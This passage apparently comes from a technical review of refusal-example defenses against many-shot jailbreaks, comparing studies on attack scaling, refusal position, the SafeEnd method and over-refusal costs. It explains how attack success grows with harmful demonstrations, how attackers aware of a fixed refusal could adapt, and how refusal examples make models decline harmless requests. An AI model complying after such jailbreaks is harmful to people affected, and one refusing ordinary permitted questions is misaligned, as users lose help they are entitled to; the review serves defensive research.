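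Against five harmful demonstrations, the same two refusals lowered the log-odds only from −0.20 to −0.58. Each harmful demonstration added about 0.56 to the log-odds in that range, so the two refusals canceled roughly two thirds of the effect of one harmful demonstration.

The mixture model can't produce this pattern. If a refusal and a harmful demonstration carry equal weight, only the difference between the two counts matters, so ten harmful demonstrations against two refusals should give the same ASR as eight against none. Wei and colleagues didn't test eight, but interpolating linearly between their log-odds at five and ten gives an estimate. The next table compares such estimates with the ASRs they measured.

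| Harmful demonstrations against refusals | ASR predicted from the difference | ASR measured |
|---|---|---|
| 5 against 1 | 32% | 38% |
| 5 against 2 | 21% | 36% |
| 10 against 1 | 81% | 59% |
| 10 against 2 | 74% | 56% |

Refusals did worse than predicted against five harmful demonstrations and better than predicted against ten. Two refusals cut the attack's odds of success by a factor of 1.5 against five and 5.3 against ten. Changing the weight given to refusals wouldn't fix both predictions, because any fixed weight implies the same factor in both cases. The random choice of harmful demonstrations might explain the gap, but the choice of requests is unlikely to, since each test used about 500.

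The undefended results aren't linear either. The first harmful demonstration raised Vicuna's log-odds by about 2.2, the next four by 0.56 each, the next five by 0.42 each, and another five by only 0.04 each. These shrinking steps fit the rule of Bigelow and colleagues, in which evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) fitted a similar rule to four open-weight models. In their rule, log-odds change with the logarithm of the number of demonstrations.

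If refusals also follow a logarithmic rule, which nobody seems to have tested, the ratio of harmful demonstrations to refusals matters more than the difference between their numbers. An attacker would then gain about as much by going from 10 harmful demonstrations to 100 as by going from 100 to 1,000. To keep up, a developer would have to multiply the number of refusals too, and the refusals are placed before every customer's request.

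Wei and colleagues tested refusal demonstrations against harmful ones only on Vicuna. With no defense, GPT-4's ASR was 1% with five harmful demonstrations, 46% with ten and 79% with fifteen. When a model's ASR rises this steeply, researchers who test a defense against only five demonstrations will find almost no attacks for it to prevent, and they won't learn how well it works against fifteen.

### Refusals and warnings against hundreds of demonstrations

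Vicuna's input could hold about 15 harmful demonstrations. Models with longer inputs can take hundreds, and *Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Anil et al., 2024) found that the attack keeps getting stronger up to that length. Anthropic's announcement of this research, also titled *Many-shot jailbreaking*, described the attack as "not trivial to deal with" and said that the company had already put some mitigations in place.

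Anil et al. describe the trend with a power law. After n harmful demonstrations, the average of −ln P, where P is the probability of a particular harmful answer, is

C × n^(−α) + K

C reflects how unlikely the answer is at the start, α reflects how fast added demonstrations make it more likely, and K is the level at which the curve flattens out. If C is 8, α is 0.5 and K is 0, then P is about 2% after 4 demonstrations, 14% after 16, 37% after 64 and 61% after 256. A defense that doubles C lowers P at 64 demonstrations from 37% to 14%, but the attacker can get back to 37% by using 256. To work against any number of demonstrations, a defense has to bring α close to zero or raise K.

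In their experiments on Claude models, safety training mostly raised C and left α about the same, including when they trained a model specifically to give harmless answers after up to ten harmful demonstrations. After enough of this targeted training, examples of refusing harmful requests no longer made a harmless answer more likely, but examples of complying still made a harmful one more likely.

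That asymmetry could explain why refusals become less effective than compliances when a prompt contains many of both, since each compliance adds new information for a model that is already likely to refuse. The evidence is indirect because these measurements didn't mix refusals with compliances.

Anil et al. also tested ICD directly. They collected 20 harmful questions, recorded Claude 2.0's refusals, checked them by hand and put the same 20 pairs before attacks containing 8 to 205 harmful demonstrations. Against 205 harmful demonstrations, the refusals lowered the ASR from 61% to 54%. That drop would not be statistically significant in an unpaired comparison, even if it were measured on all 256 test questions. The paper is unclear about how many were used, because the main text gives the result for requests involving deception, while the appendix describes questions from every category of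 harm.

A written warning lowered the ASR from the same 61% to 2%. Anil et al. put one paragraph before the attack, telling the model that the coming question might be an attempt to trick it and that it was free to refuse. They put a shorter reminder after the attack. The trend was similar for shorter attacks.

The two defenses also differed in position. The refusals came at the very beginning, with up to 205 harmful demonstrations between them and the request. Part of the warning came at the end, directly before the model's answer. Anil et al. didn't test refusals at the end or a warning only at the start, so it's unclear how much of the gap is due to position and how much to instructions working better than examples.

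They also wrote that adding more refusals might work but would be impractical, because the defense would have to grow with the attack.

### What stands closest to the request

Dai and Patel measured the effect of position, using ordinary helpful exchanges instead of refusals. They gave each model 32 harmful and 32 harmless demonstrations as earlier turns of the conversation, then asked one of 1,404 harmful questions. They varied only the order of the demonstrations, and counted an answer as compliance unless a classifier labeled it a refusal.

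On three of the four models, compliance was highest when the harmful demonstrations came last, right before the question. It was lower when the two kinds alternated or were in random order, and lowest when the harmful ones came first or in the middle. Putting the harmful demonstrations last instead of first raised compliance by about 35 points on Gemma-4-31B, 19 on Llama-3.1-8B and 13 on OLMo-3.1-32B. Harmful demonstrations had nearly the same effect at the start as in the middle, so their effect seems to depend on whether any of them are close to the question.

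This is a problem for standard ICD, which puts refusals at the start of the conversation. The attacker gets the most influential position, and every turn the attacker adds moves the refusals further from the request.

In a separate experiment, Dai and Patel kept the number of harmful demonstrations fixed and added harmless exchanges before them. By their fitted coefficients, assuming natural logarithms, 32 harmless exchanges cut the odds of compliance by a factor of about 1.9 on Llama-3.1-8B and 2.0 on Gemma. They had no clear effect on OLMo and slightly raised the odds on GPT-OSS-20B. In the tests described below, ten refusals did no better on Llama than the 32 harmless exchanges did here, though the attacks and judges differ. Dai and Patel leave the use of harmless examples as a defense to future work.

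Dai and Patel's experiment also shows that some models barely have this weakness. GPT-OSS-20B's compliance stayed low across all orderings, and they suspect that its developer trained it against harmful demonstrations. Such a model would not need added refusals. But *REFLECTOR* (2026) reports that its untreated base model stopped 76% of attacks with no harmful demonstrations and none with 16. The same model resisted attacks much better after it was trained to notice and correct mistakes while answering. A developer should therefore measure a model's ASR with different numbers of harmful demonstrations before adding any defense.

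### One refusal after the request

Chen and colleagues compared standard ICD with SafeEnd, which places a single refusal demonstration after the user's request. They assumed an attacker who can fill the conversation but can't see the model's internals, and a defender who can add text but not remove it. They tested two open-weight models and two commercial ones, using the safety classifier LlamaGuard-3 as the judge.

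Besides the many-shot attack, the experiments included one that escalates gradually over a conversation and one in which an automated attacker adapts its messages over several turns. Each cell below gives three attack success rates on the HarmBench requests, in percent and in this order: with no defense, with ten refusals at the start, and with one refusal after the request.

| Model | Many-shot | Gradual escalation | Automated attacker |
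|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5 → 55.0 → 4.2 | 77.0 → 66.0 → 0.0 | 60.0 → 52.0 → 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5 → 34.0 → 3.5 | 48.8 → 41.5 → 0.0 | 42.0 → 35.5 → 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2 → 9.7 → 4.5 | 46.0 → 44.5 → 0.0 | 89.3 → 88.0 → 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5 → 9.8 → 4.2 | 57.0 → 55.0 → 0.0 | 36.4 → 34.8 → 0.0 |

Ten refusals at the start barely helped against the many-shot attack, cutting the odds of success by a factor of 1.4 on Llama and 1.06 on GPT-4o. Wei and colleagues' two refusals had cut them by a factor of 5.3 on Vicuna, even though there were ten harmful demonstrations, a worse ratio than ten refusals against the 32 that Chen and colleagues report using. So neither the difference between the numbers of refusals and harmful demonstrations nor their ratio predicts how well refusals work across models. Refusals may have helped Vicuna most because it had the least safety training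 of these models and so the most room to improve.

SafeEnd also did far better than two defenses that retrain the model, under which the many-shot attack succeeded against Llama 25.0% and 28.0% of the time. To test whether the refusal's position explained SafeEnd's success, Chen and colleagues tried the same refusal in three positions on Llama.

| Position of the refusal | Many-shot | Gradual escalation |
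|---|---|---|
| No refusal | 63.5% | 77.0% |
| Start of the input | 58.0% | 71.5% |
| Middle of the attack | 42.5% | 55.8% |
| After the request | 4.2% | 0.0% |

Under the many-shot attack, the refusal cut the odds of success by a factor of 1.3 when placed at the start, 2.4 in the middle and about 40 after the request. The improvement from start to middle is a recency effect one would expect from Dai and Patel's results, though they found no such difference when they moved harmful demonstrations. The further gain from moving the refusal after the request is so much larger that it may have another cause.

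Moving the refusal from the middle to the end brings it closer to the answer and also means the user's request is no longer the last message. Placing the refusal after all the harmful demonstrations but directly before the request would separate these two effects, but Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

### Which message the model answers

If a user asks for help with forged documents, SafeEnd then adds its question about bypassing security checks, followed by a refusal, and the model writes the next message. Chen and colleagues give the order as the attack, the request and then the safety demonstration, but they don't show how the finished conversation is laid out.

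If the researchers added the pair as real turns, the conversation ends with the assistant refusing the latest question. The earlier request for forged documents is still unanswered, and the model has to write a second assistant message in a row. It could return to that request, add to the refusal, or write almost nothing. Some interfaces treat a final assistant message as the start of the model's own answer, and with those the model would just continue the refusal. If the researchers instead pasted the pair as text at the end of the user's message, the model would be answering one message that contains both the request and a finished exchange about something else.

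LlamaGuard-3 checks for unsafe content, so it would count an empty reply or an answer to the wrong question as safe. Part of the fall in ASR could therefore come from the model losing track of the request.

The results on harmless tasks are evidence against the simplest version of this worry. Llama's score in grade-school mathematics hardly changed under SafeEnd, and it would have dropped if the model had kept responding to the question about security checks. If the layout was the same in both kinds of test, the model must usually answer the harmless request instead.

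It might still do so less often when the request is harmful. After a long attack, the harmful request is further back in the prompt and a refusal comes just before the model's reply, so the model may be more likely to continue the refusal than to answer the request. The defense would have worked, since the user would get no harmful answer. But the protection would depend on this awkward layout, and a small change to the prompt format could remove it.

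The exact zeros are another reason to read the replies. SafeEnd had an ASR of 0.0% in all 16 tests of the escalating and automated attacks, which covered four models and two lists of requests. Yet without a defense, those attacks were usually stronger than the many-shot attack. The last message in a gradual attack often makes sense only as a continuation of the earlier ones. An unrelated exchange about security checks could break that connection, leaving the model with nothing harmful to continue.

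A developer who wants to use SafeEnd should look for the exact layout in the code that the paper links to, or print the final string that their own system sends to the model. Four further checks would show what the appended refusal does:

1. Put the refusal directly before the user's last message, so that the request comes last. If the ASR stays about as low, being near the answer is enough, and there is no doubt about which message the model answers.
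2. Replace the refusal with a harmless exchange after the request, such as a question about the capital of France and its answer. If the ASR falls as far as before, the refusal's content isn't what protects the model.
3. Keep the refusal after the request, then repeat the request after it. A rise in the ASR would suggest that the model had been overlooking the original.
4. Read a sample of the replies and sort them into refusals of the actual request, replies to the example, and empty or irrelevant replies.

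A developer can't always put text between the harmful demonstrations and the request. If the whole attack is pasted into a single user message, the developer would first have to work out where the request begins. Otherwise, the developer can only place text close to the answer by adding it after the message. A written reminder may work better there than an example, because an example includes its own question, which the model might answer by mistake.

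### Unexplained numbers in the SafeEnd results

Chen and colleagues label their main results as attacks with 32 harmful demonstrations, and report an ASR of 63.5% for undefended Llama and 39.5% for Qwen. But when they describe how the ASR changes with the length of the attack, they say that Llama peaked at 63.5% with 64 demonstrations, and that Qwen rose from 22.0% at 32 to 39.5% at greater lengths. Perhaps the main results show each model at its most vulnerable length, and the label is wrong.

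The mismatch matters most for Qwen. If its 34.0% with ten refusals comes from attacks with 32 demonstrations, it should be compared with 22.0%, and the refusals made Qwen less safe. If it comes from the longer attacks, the refusals helped slightly.

The results for ICD are also strangely uniform. In all eight tests on Llama (four attacks, each with two lists of requests), ten example refusals reduced the number of successful attacks by between 12.5% and 14.3%. In *SoK*, which tested ICD on the same model, the reduction ranged from 9% for the rewriting attack to 100% for requests in cipher. The two studies used different attacks, so their results don't contradict each other, but a defense is rarely about equally effective against attacks that work in such different ways. Chen and colleagues give no margins of error, which would help in judging how unusual this uniformity is.

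The test may also favor the defense because the attack and the defense are so similar. Every harmful request in the many-shot attack begins with "How can I", and so does the request in SafeEnd's example. The model could therefore treat the refusal as the next item in the attacker's series, with a different ending. This may be a good reason for developers to match an example's format to the attacks they expect, but the defense could be less effective against attacks in another format.

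Chen and colleagues report that SafeEnd's ASR stayed stable as the attack grew from 32 to 256 demonstrations, never exceeding 4.2% on Llama or 3.5% on Qwen. This is also hard to reconcile with their theory, which explains SafeEnd as a fixed push toward refusal added to a push toward compliance that grows with the attack. Undefended Qwen's odds of complying rose by a factor of 2.3 over that range, so with a fixed push the defended odds should have risen by a similar factor. The stability would be easier to explain if the refusal worked through its place in the conversation, either because it is recent or because it displaces the request.

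As of early October 2026, no one seems to have independently replicated SafeEnd. The improvement is too large to be a sampling error, and Anil et al.'s results with a warning placed partly after the request are consistent with it. The general claim that text near the answer has more influence is therefore better supported than the 4.2% figure.

### Attackers who know where the refusal is

Chen and colleagues tested no attackers who knew about the appended refusal, and they leave more adaptive attackers to future work. Their automated attacker adapts to a model's replies, but they don't specify whether they ran it against the defended model or replayed conversations recorded without the defense. The difference could be large, because in Wang, Shi and colleagues' tests on Vicuna-13B, an attacker that adapted to ordinary ICD regained nearly all of its success.

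SafeEnd could be more vulnerable to such an attacker than ICD because its example is short, public and identical for every user, so the attacker can write a message knowing what will follow it. A developer could vary the example's wording and subject between requests, but no published work has tested this, and the attacker would still know the example's position.

A test against attackers who know the defense should run the attack with different numbers of harmful demonstrations, such as 8, 32, 128 and 256. If the attack success rate under the defense rises with the number of demonstrations, the defense only makes the attacker use a longer prompt.

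Developers can also limit how much text an attacker can use. A help desk whose customers type one-line questions could reject messages of several thousand words. An application that stores the conversation itself doesn't have to accept assistant turns that a user invented. Anil et al. note that shorter limits make a model less useful, which matters more for products that read long documents. Limits also don't stop every attack of this type. The 2024 paper *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses* reports success rates above 80% with only a few harmful demonstrations, even against some defended models.

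## What the examples cost on harmless requests

In most products, nearly all requests are harmless. ICD may make the model give worse answers to these requests or refuse them, and the added examples take extra tokens and time to process.

### Quality of the answers

Wei and colleagues tested ICD on two benchmarks. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, such as deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. MT-Bench rates a model's answers in conversation on a ten-point scale.

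| Benchmark | Model | No refusals | One refusal | Two refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | Vicuna-7B | 70.3 | 68.4 | 69.8 |
| GLUE | GPT-4 | 88.1 | 88.7 | 89.4 |
| MT-Bench | Vicuna-7B | 6.68 | 6.78 | 6.59 |
| MT-Bench | GPT-4 | 8.89 | 9.17 | 9.24 |

Vicuna lost 1.9 points on GLUE with one refusal example but only 0.5 with two, so much of the change is probably noise. GPT-4 improved on both benchmarks with each added refusal, and Wei and colleagues leave the explanation to later work. Based on these results, they write that ICD, unlike filters that reject harmless prompts, "does not have this concern".

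Chen and colleagues tested four models on seven benchmarks and found that ICD with ten refusals slightly lowered all 28 scores, by 0.2 to 1.5 points. The smallest losses were on MT-Bench, but it uses a ten-point scale, so its losses of 0.2 or 0.3 equal 2 or 3 points on a 100-point scale. SafeEnd, which puts a single refusal after the request, lowered scores by 0.1 to 0.7 points, less than ICD in every case.

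Any one of these losses could be due to chance. GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics, has about 1,300 questions, so a score of 78% has a margin of error of about 2.2 points, which is larger than any of the losses. Chance is a less likely explanation for 28 losses out of 28. But the results are as uniform as the same paper's attack results for ICD, so it would be good for another group to reproduce them.

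In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 11 defenses, including ICD, on small open-weight models. They measured the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B on five sets of questions. In 14 of the 15 combinations of model and question set, ICD changed accuracy by between −3.0 and +2.2 points. The exception was Llama's accuracy on health questions, which fell from 53% to 36%. That set has about 900 questions, so the drop is too large to be due to chance.

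Zhang and colleagues don't explain it either. The refusal example may have made Llama decline medical questions, and a refusal counts as a wrong answer. Or the examples may have changed the wording of its answers so that the scoring program missed correct ones. Mistral and Qwen2 answered the same health questions about as well as before, so the subject alone isn't the cause. Reading a few dozen of the wrong answers would probably show the cause.

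### Why capability benchmarks miss over-refusal

Almost no prompt in a capability benchmark looks dangerous, so a model that has just seen a refusal about hacking has no reason to refuse an arithmetic problem. Its benchmark scores would collapse if it began to refuse everything, but they can't show whether it refuses harmless questions that contain alarming words.

Even a benchmark with the same mix of requests as the product would barely show an increase in refusals of harmless requests that sound alarming. Suppose these make up 1% of requests, and a defense raises the refusal rate on them from 5% to 50%. The overall score would fall by 0.45 percentage points, well within the margin of error, although half the people with such a question would get no answer.

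*LLM Improvement for Jailbreak Defense*, a paper on a different defense, also criticizes safety tests for mostly reporting the ASR, which would be zero for a program that refused everything. It proposes comparing defenses the way one compares binary classifiers. A complete report would then give two error rates, the share of harmful requests that the model answers and the share of harmless requests that it refuses.

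Researchers commonly use two prompt sets, XSTest and OKTest, to measure the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless prompts that a model declines or fails to help with. XSTest has 250 harmless questions that superficially resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, and 200 harmful questions for contrast. OKTest, as Chen and colleagues describe it, consists of everyday questions that a model should answer without hesitation.

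### How many harmless questions ICD refuses

Zhang and colleagues measured ICD's effect on harmless requests most directly, using XSTest and ordinary user questions from the Open Assistant dataset. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal, and the researchers checked 200 labels by hand. When asked "Why should black beans never be president?", a model with ICD replied that it couldn't give "guidance on harmful behavior such as racial discrimination".

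The table gives the full-refusal rate for ten of the twelve pairs of model and test.

| Test | Model | No defense | ICD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant | Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 4.7% |
| Open Assistant | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 4.3% |
| Open Assistant | Mistral-7B | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| Open Assistant | Phi-3.5-mini | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| Open Assistant | Qwen2-7B | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| XSTest | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6.8% | 11.7% |
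| XSTest | Gemma-2-9B | 6.4% | 7.2% |
| XSTest | Mistral-7B | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| XSTest | Phi-3.5-mini | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| XSTest | Qwen2-7B | 8.0% | 6.4% |

Refusals rose in nine of the ten pairs, each time by only a handful of requests. The paper lists the Open Assistant test as having 1,000 prompts, but the published rates move in steps of about 0.4 points, which suggests about 250. At that size, Llama's refusals would have risen from four to eleven. If ICD had no effect, the chance of at least nine rises in ten pairs would be about 1%. The true chance is a bit higher because the pairs share models and so are not independent.

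The average rise was 1.5 points on Open Assistant and 1.8 on XSTest. The similar rise on both is a problem for developers, because in most products ordinary questions, like those in Open Assistant, vastly outnumber harmless ones that sound alarming, like those in XSTest.

Phi's published partial-refusal rate on XSTest rose from 8.4% to 22.4%, much more than its full-refusal rate did. The partial rate must include full refusals, because under one of the other defenses Phi's two rates add up to 111%. With the examples, then, Phi withheld some or all of its help on more than a fifth of the harmless questions. The partial rates for Gemma and Mistral can't include full refusals, because they are sometimes lower than the full-refusal rates. Phi's partial rate therefore can't be compared directly with theirs, though each model can still be compared with itself.

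In the same study, ICD had almost no effect on the harmful questions in XSTest. The models answered 18.5% of them on average without a defense and 18.1% with ICD, and three of the six models answered more of them with ICD. The defense was built to stop jailbreaks, which these questions don't contain. But if most of the harmful requests a product receives are also plain ones, ICD could make it refuse more harmless requests while blocking very few additional harmful ones.

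### Over-refusal in tests of SafeEnd and role prompts

Chen and colleagues measured over-refusal for SafeEnd and for MUSE, a defense that retrains the model. They left ICD out of that comparison, so their results don't show whether ICD's ten refusals at the start cause more over-refusal than SafeEnd's one at the end.

| Model | Test | No defense | SafeEnd | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | XSTest | 9.0% | 9.2% | 28.0% |
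| Llama-3.1-8B | OKTest | 8.0% | 8.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | XSTest | 19.3% | 19.7% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | OKTest | 1.6% | 3.2% | 11.6% |

SafeEnd left three of the four rates almost unchanged and doubled the fourth. The doubling might be due to chance, since on 250 prompts it would mean eight refusals instead of four. The rates also depend on what counts as a refusal, so they can be safely compared only within one study. Without any defense, Llama-3.1-8B refused 9.0% of the harmless XSTest questions by this count and 4.8% by Zhang and colleagues' count of full refusals.

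Wang and colleagues wrapped the XSTest questions in jailbreak templates, so their results don't cleanly measure how the examples affect ordinary harmless requests. Pangu-7B refused 78.0% of the wrapped prompts. If the test included all 450 questions, 200 (44%) of which are harmful, Pangu must have refused at least 60% of the harmless ones. These refusals would affect few real users, who rarely put harmless questions inside known jailbreak templates.

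Their over-refusal index is also flawed because it subtracts the share of unsafe answers from the share of refusals. A model that refused every harmful question and answered every harmless one would still score 44 points. They also report these refusal rates by model, not by defense, so readers cannot work out how much the refusal examples added.

### Showing the model some answers as well

Varshney, Dolin and colleagues (2024) report the largest effect in the literature in *The Art of Defending*. They assembled about 5,500 harmless prompts and 5,300 harmful ones, nearly all without a jailbreak, and trained two small classifiers to judge the responses. On harmless prompts, they counted abstentions, meaning responses in which the model didn't answer. They took the few-shot examples from a separate dataset, so none appeared in the test.

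The results below are for Llama-2-7B.

| Examples in the prompt | Unsafe answers to harmful prompts | Abstentions on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 0.4% |
| One refusal | 1.1% | 38.1% |
| Two refusals | 0.3% | 43.4% |
| Three refusals | 0.2% | 40.6% |
| Five refusals | 0.2% | 39.9% |
| Two refusals and two answers | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| Three refusals and three answers | 3.4% | 1.9% |
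| Four refusals and four answers | 3.4% | 2.5% |

With one refusal in the prompt, Llama-2 declined more than a third of ordinary requests, including requests to explain photosynthesis and to describe methods of time management. These weren't XSTest-style trick questions. The mixture model predicts no over-refusal, so it can't account for these refusals. Llama-2 seems to have learned from a single example that the assistant in this conversation turns questions down.

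Using fewer refusal examples does not solve the problem, because the first one caused nearly all the added abstentions. Adding examples of harmless requests being answered did help. With two refusals and two answered harmless requests in the prompt, abstentions fell from 43.4% to 1.5%, while unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 3.5%. In a test of this size, that is about 2,300 fewer abstentions and about 170 more unsafe answers. This balanced prompt also did better on both measures than a written safety instruction, which resulted in 7.9% unsafe answers and 2.3% abstentions.

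Two other models did well with balanced examples. On Orca-2-7B, unsafe answers fell from 45.2% to 8.4%, while abstentions rose only slightly, from 1.2% to 1.5%. Both rates fell on Vicuna-7B, unsafe answers from 38.9% to 13.9% and abstentions from 8.5% to 2.3%.

It isn't clear how far the 38% carries over to other models. Zhang and colleagues found a rise of 2.7 points on Llama-3.1-8B, a later model from the same family. In Wei and colleagues' tests, Vicuna's GLUE score fell by only 1.9 points with one refusal example, and it would have fallen much further if the model had declined a third of the tasks. The 38% might be due to Llama-2's safety training or to the formatting of the examples, for instance as pasted text instead of real turns. A developer can check a model for this problem in an afternoon by running a few hundred ordinary requests with and without the examples.

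The evidence for adding answered examples comes from plain harmful prompts, and no one has tested whether a balanced set protects as well against jailbreaks. No one seems to have compared different kinds of answered example either. If the XSTest refusal rate were the problem, I would first try a harmless question that sounds alarming, followed by a helpful answer. That would mark the boundary between harmful and harmless requests more precisely than a question about photosynthesis would.

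### Tokens and delay

Wei and colleagues found that one refusal slowed Vicuna by 1% and two slowed it by 2%, while GPT-4 slowed by less than 1%. Chen and colleagues report that ten refusals added about 0.3 seconds on Llama-3.1-8B, and SafeEnd's single refusal added 0.05 seconds. They measured both delays on attacks with 64 harmful demonstrations, where the input is already long.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests on the much shorter Open Assistant questions, ICD added 47 to 52 tokens, about the length of one short exchange. That more than doubled the average input on five of the six models.

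Yet all six models finished sooner with ICD than without it, because they wrote less and generating text takes far more time than reading it.

| Model | Change in output tokens | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −30% | −30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −19% | −19% |
| Gemma-2-9B | −16% | −17% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | −7% | −7% |
| Qwen2-7B | −7% | −6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | −3% | −1% |

If an output token costs four times as much as an input token, the bill falls on all six models. But the saving comes from shorter answers, which may be worse. Extra refusals are too rare to explain the shortening, since Mistral refused only 1.5 percentage points more of these questions outright and its answers were 30% shorter. More likely, the models copied the brevity of the example. Some customers would welcome shorter answers and others would miss the detail, so a developer should compare answer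 lengths before counting the time saved as a benefit.

### Weighing wrongful refusals against harmful answers

Suppose a developer is considering SafeEnd for a product built on Qwen2.5-7B. The product receives a million requests, of which 20,000 are harmless but borderline, 1,000 are many-shot attacks and 979,000 are ordinary.

At the OKTest rates, the model wrongly refuses 320 of the borderline requests without the defense and 640 with it. At Chen and colleagues' attack success rates of 39.5% and 3.5%, it gives 395 harmful answers without the defense and 35 with it. The defense therefore prevents 360 harmful answers and adds 320 wrongful refusals.

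The balance depends heavily on the mix of requests.

| Borderline requests | Attacks | Extra wrongful refusals | Harmful answers prevented | Extra refusals per harmful answer prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 320 | 360 | 0.9 |
| 20,000 | 5,000 | 320 | 1,800 | 0.2 |
| 20,000 | 100 | 320 | 36 | 8.9 |
| 50,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 360 | 2.2 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 80 | 360 | 0.2 |

The two columns are equal when there are 22.5 borderline requests for every attack. A pharmacy's chatbot could easily exceed that ratio because it gets many innocent questions about overdoses, while a public demo that strangers try to break could fall far below it.

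The number of wrongful refusals also depends on the test. With the XSTest rates for the same model, the defense adds 80 instead of 320. The defense prevents fewer harmful answers when the model is already safer. On GPT-4o, SafeEnd lowered the many-shot attack's success rate by only 5.7 points, which would prevent 57 harmful answers here.

Few developers would treat one harmful answer and one wrongful refusal as equally bad. If a harmful answer is *w* times as bad, the defense is worth having when

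*w* × (harmful answers prevented) > extra wrongful refusals

With *w* = 10, the developer in the first row would accept up to 3,600 extra refusals. *w* depends on what the product could help someone do and on how easily someone whose question is refused can get the answer elsewhere.

The weakest assumption in the calculation so far is that the 979,000 ordinary requests are unaffected. With *w* = 10, the benefit disappears if the refusal rate on ordinary requests rises by about a third of a percentage point. Zhang and colleagues measured a rise of 0.8 points on ordinary questions for Qwen2-7B under ICD. SafeEnd may do better, but the same rise would add about 7,800 wrongful refusals, far more than all the borderline ones.

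Confirming a rise in the refusal rate from 1.6% to 1.9% would take around 25,000 prompts with the examples and another 25,000 without, or fewer if the developer runs the same prompts both ways and compares the results one by one. All the published tests of refusal examples are much smaller. The developer of a product with a million requests has enough data, and can add the examples to half of the requests, compare the refusal rates, and read a sample of the refusals from each half to find out how many were wrong.
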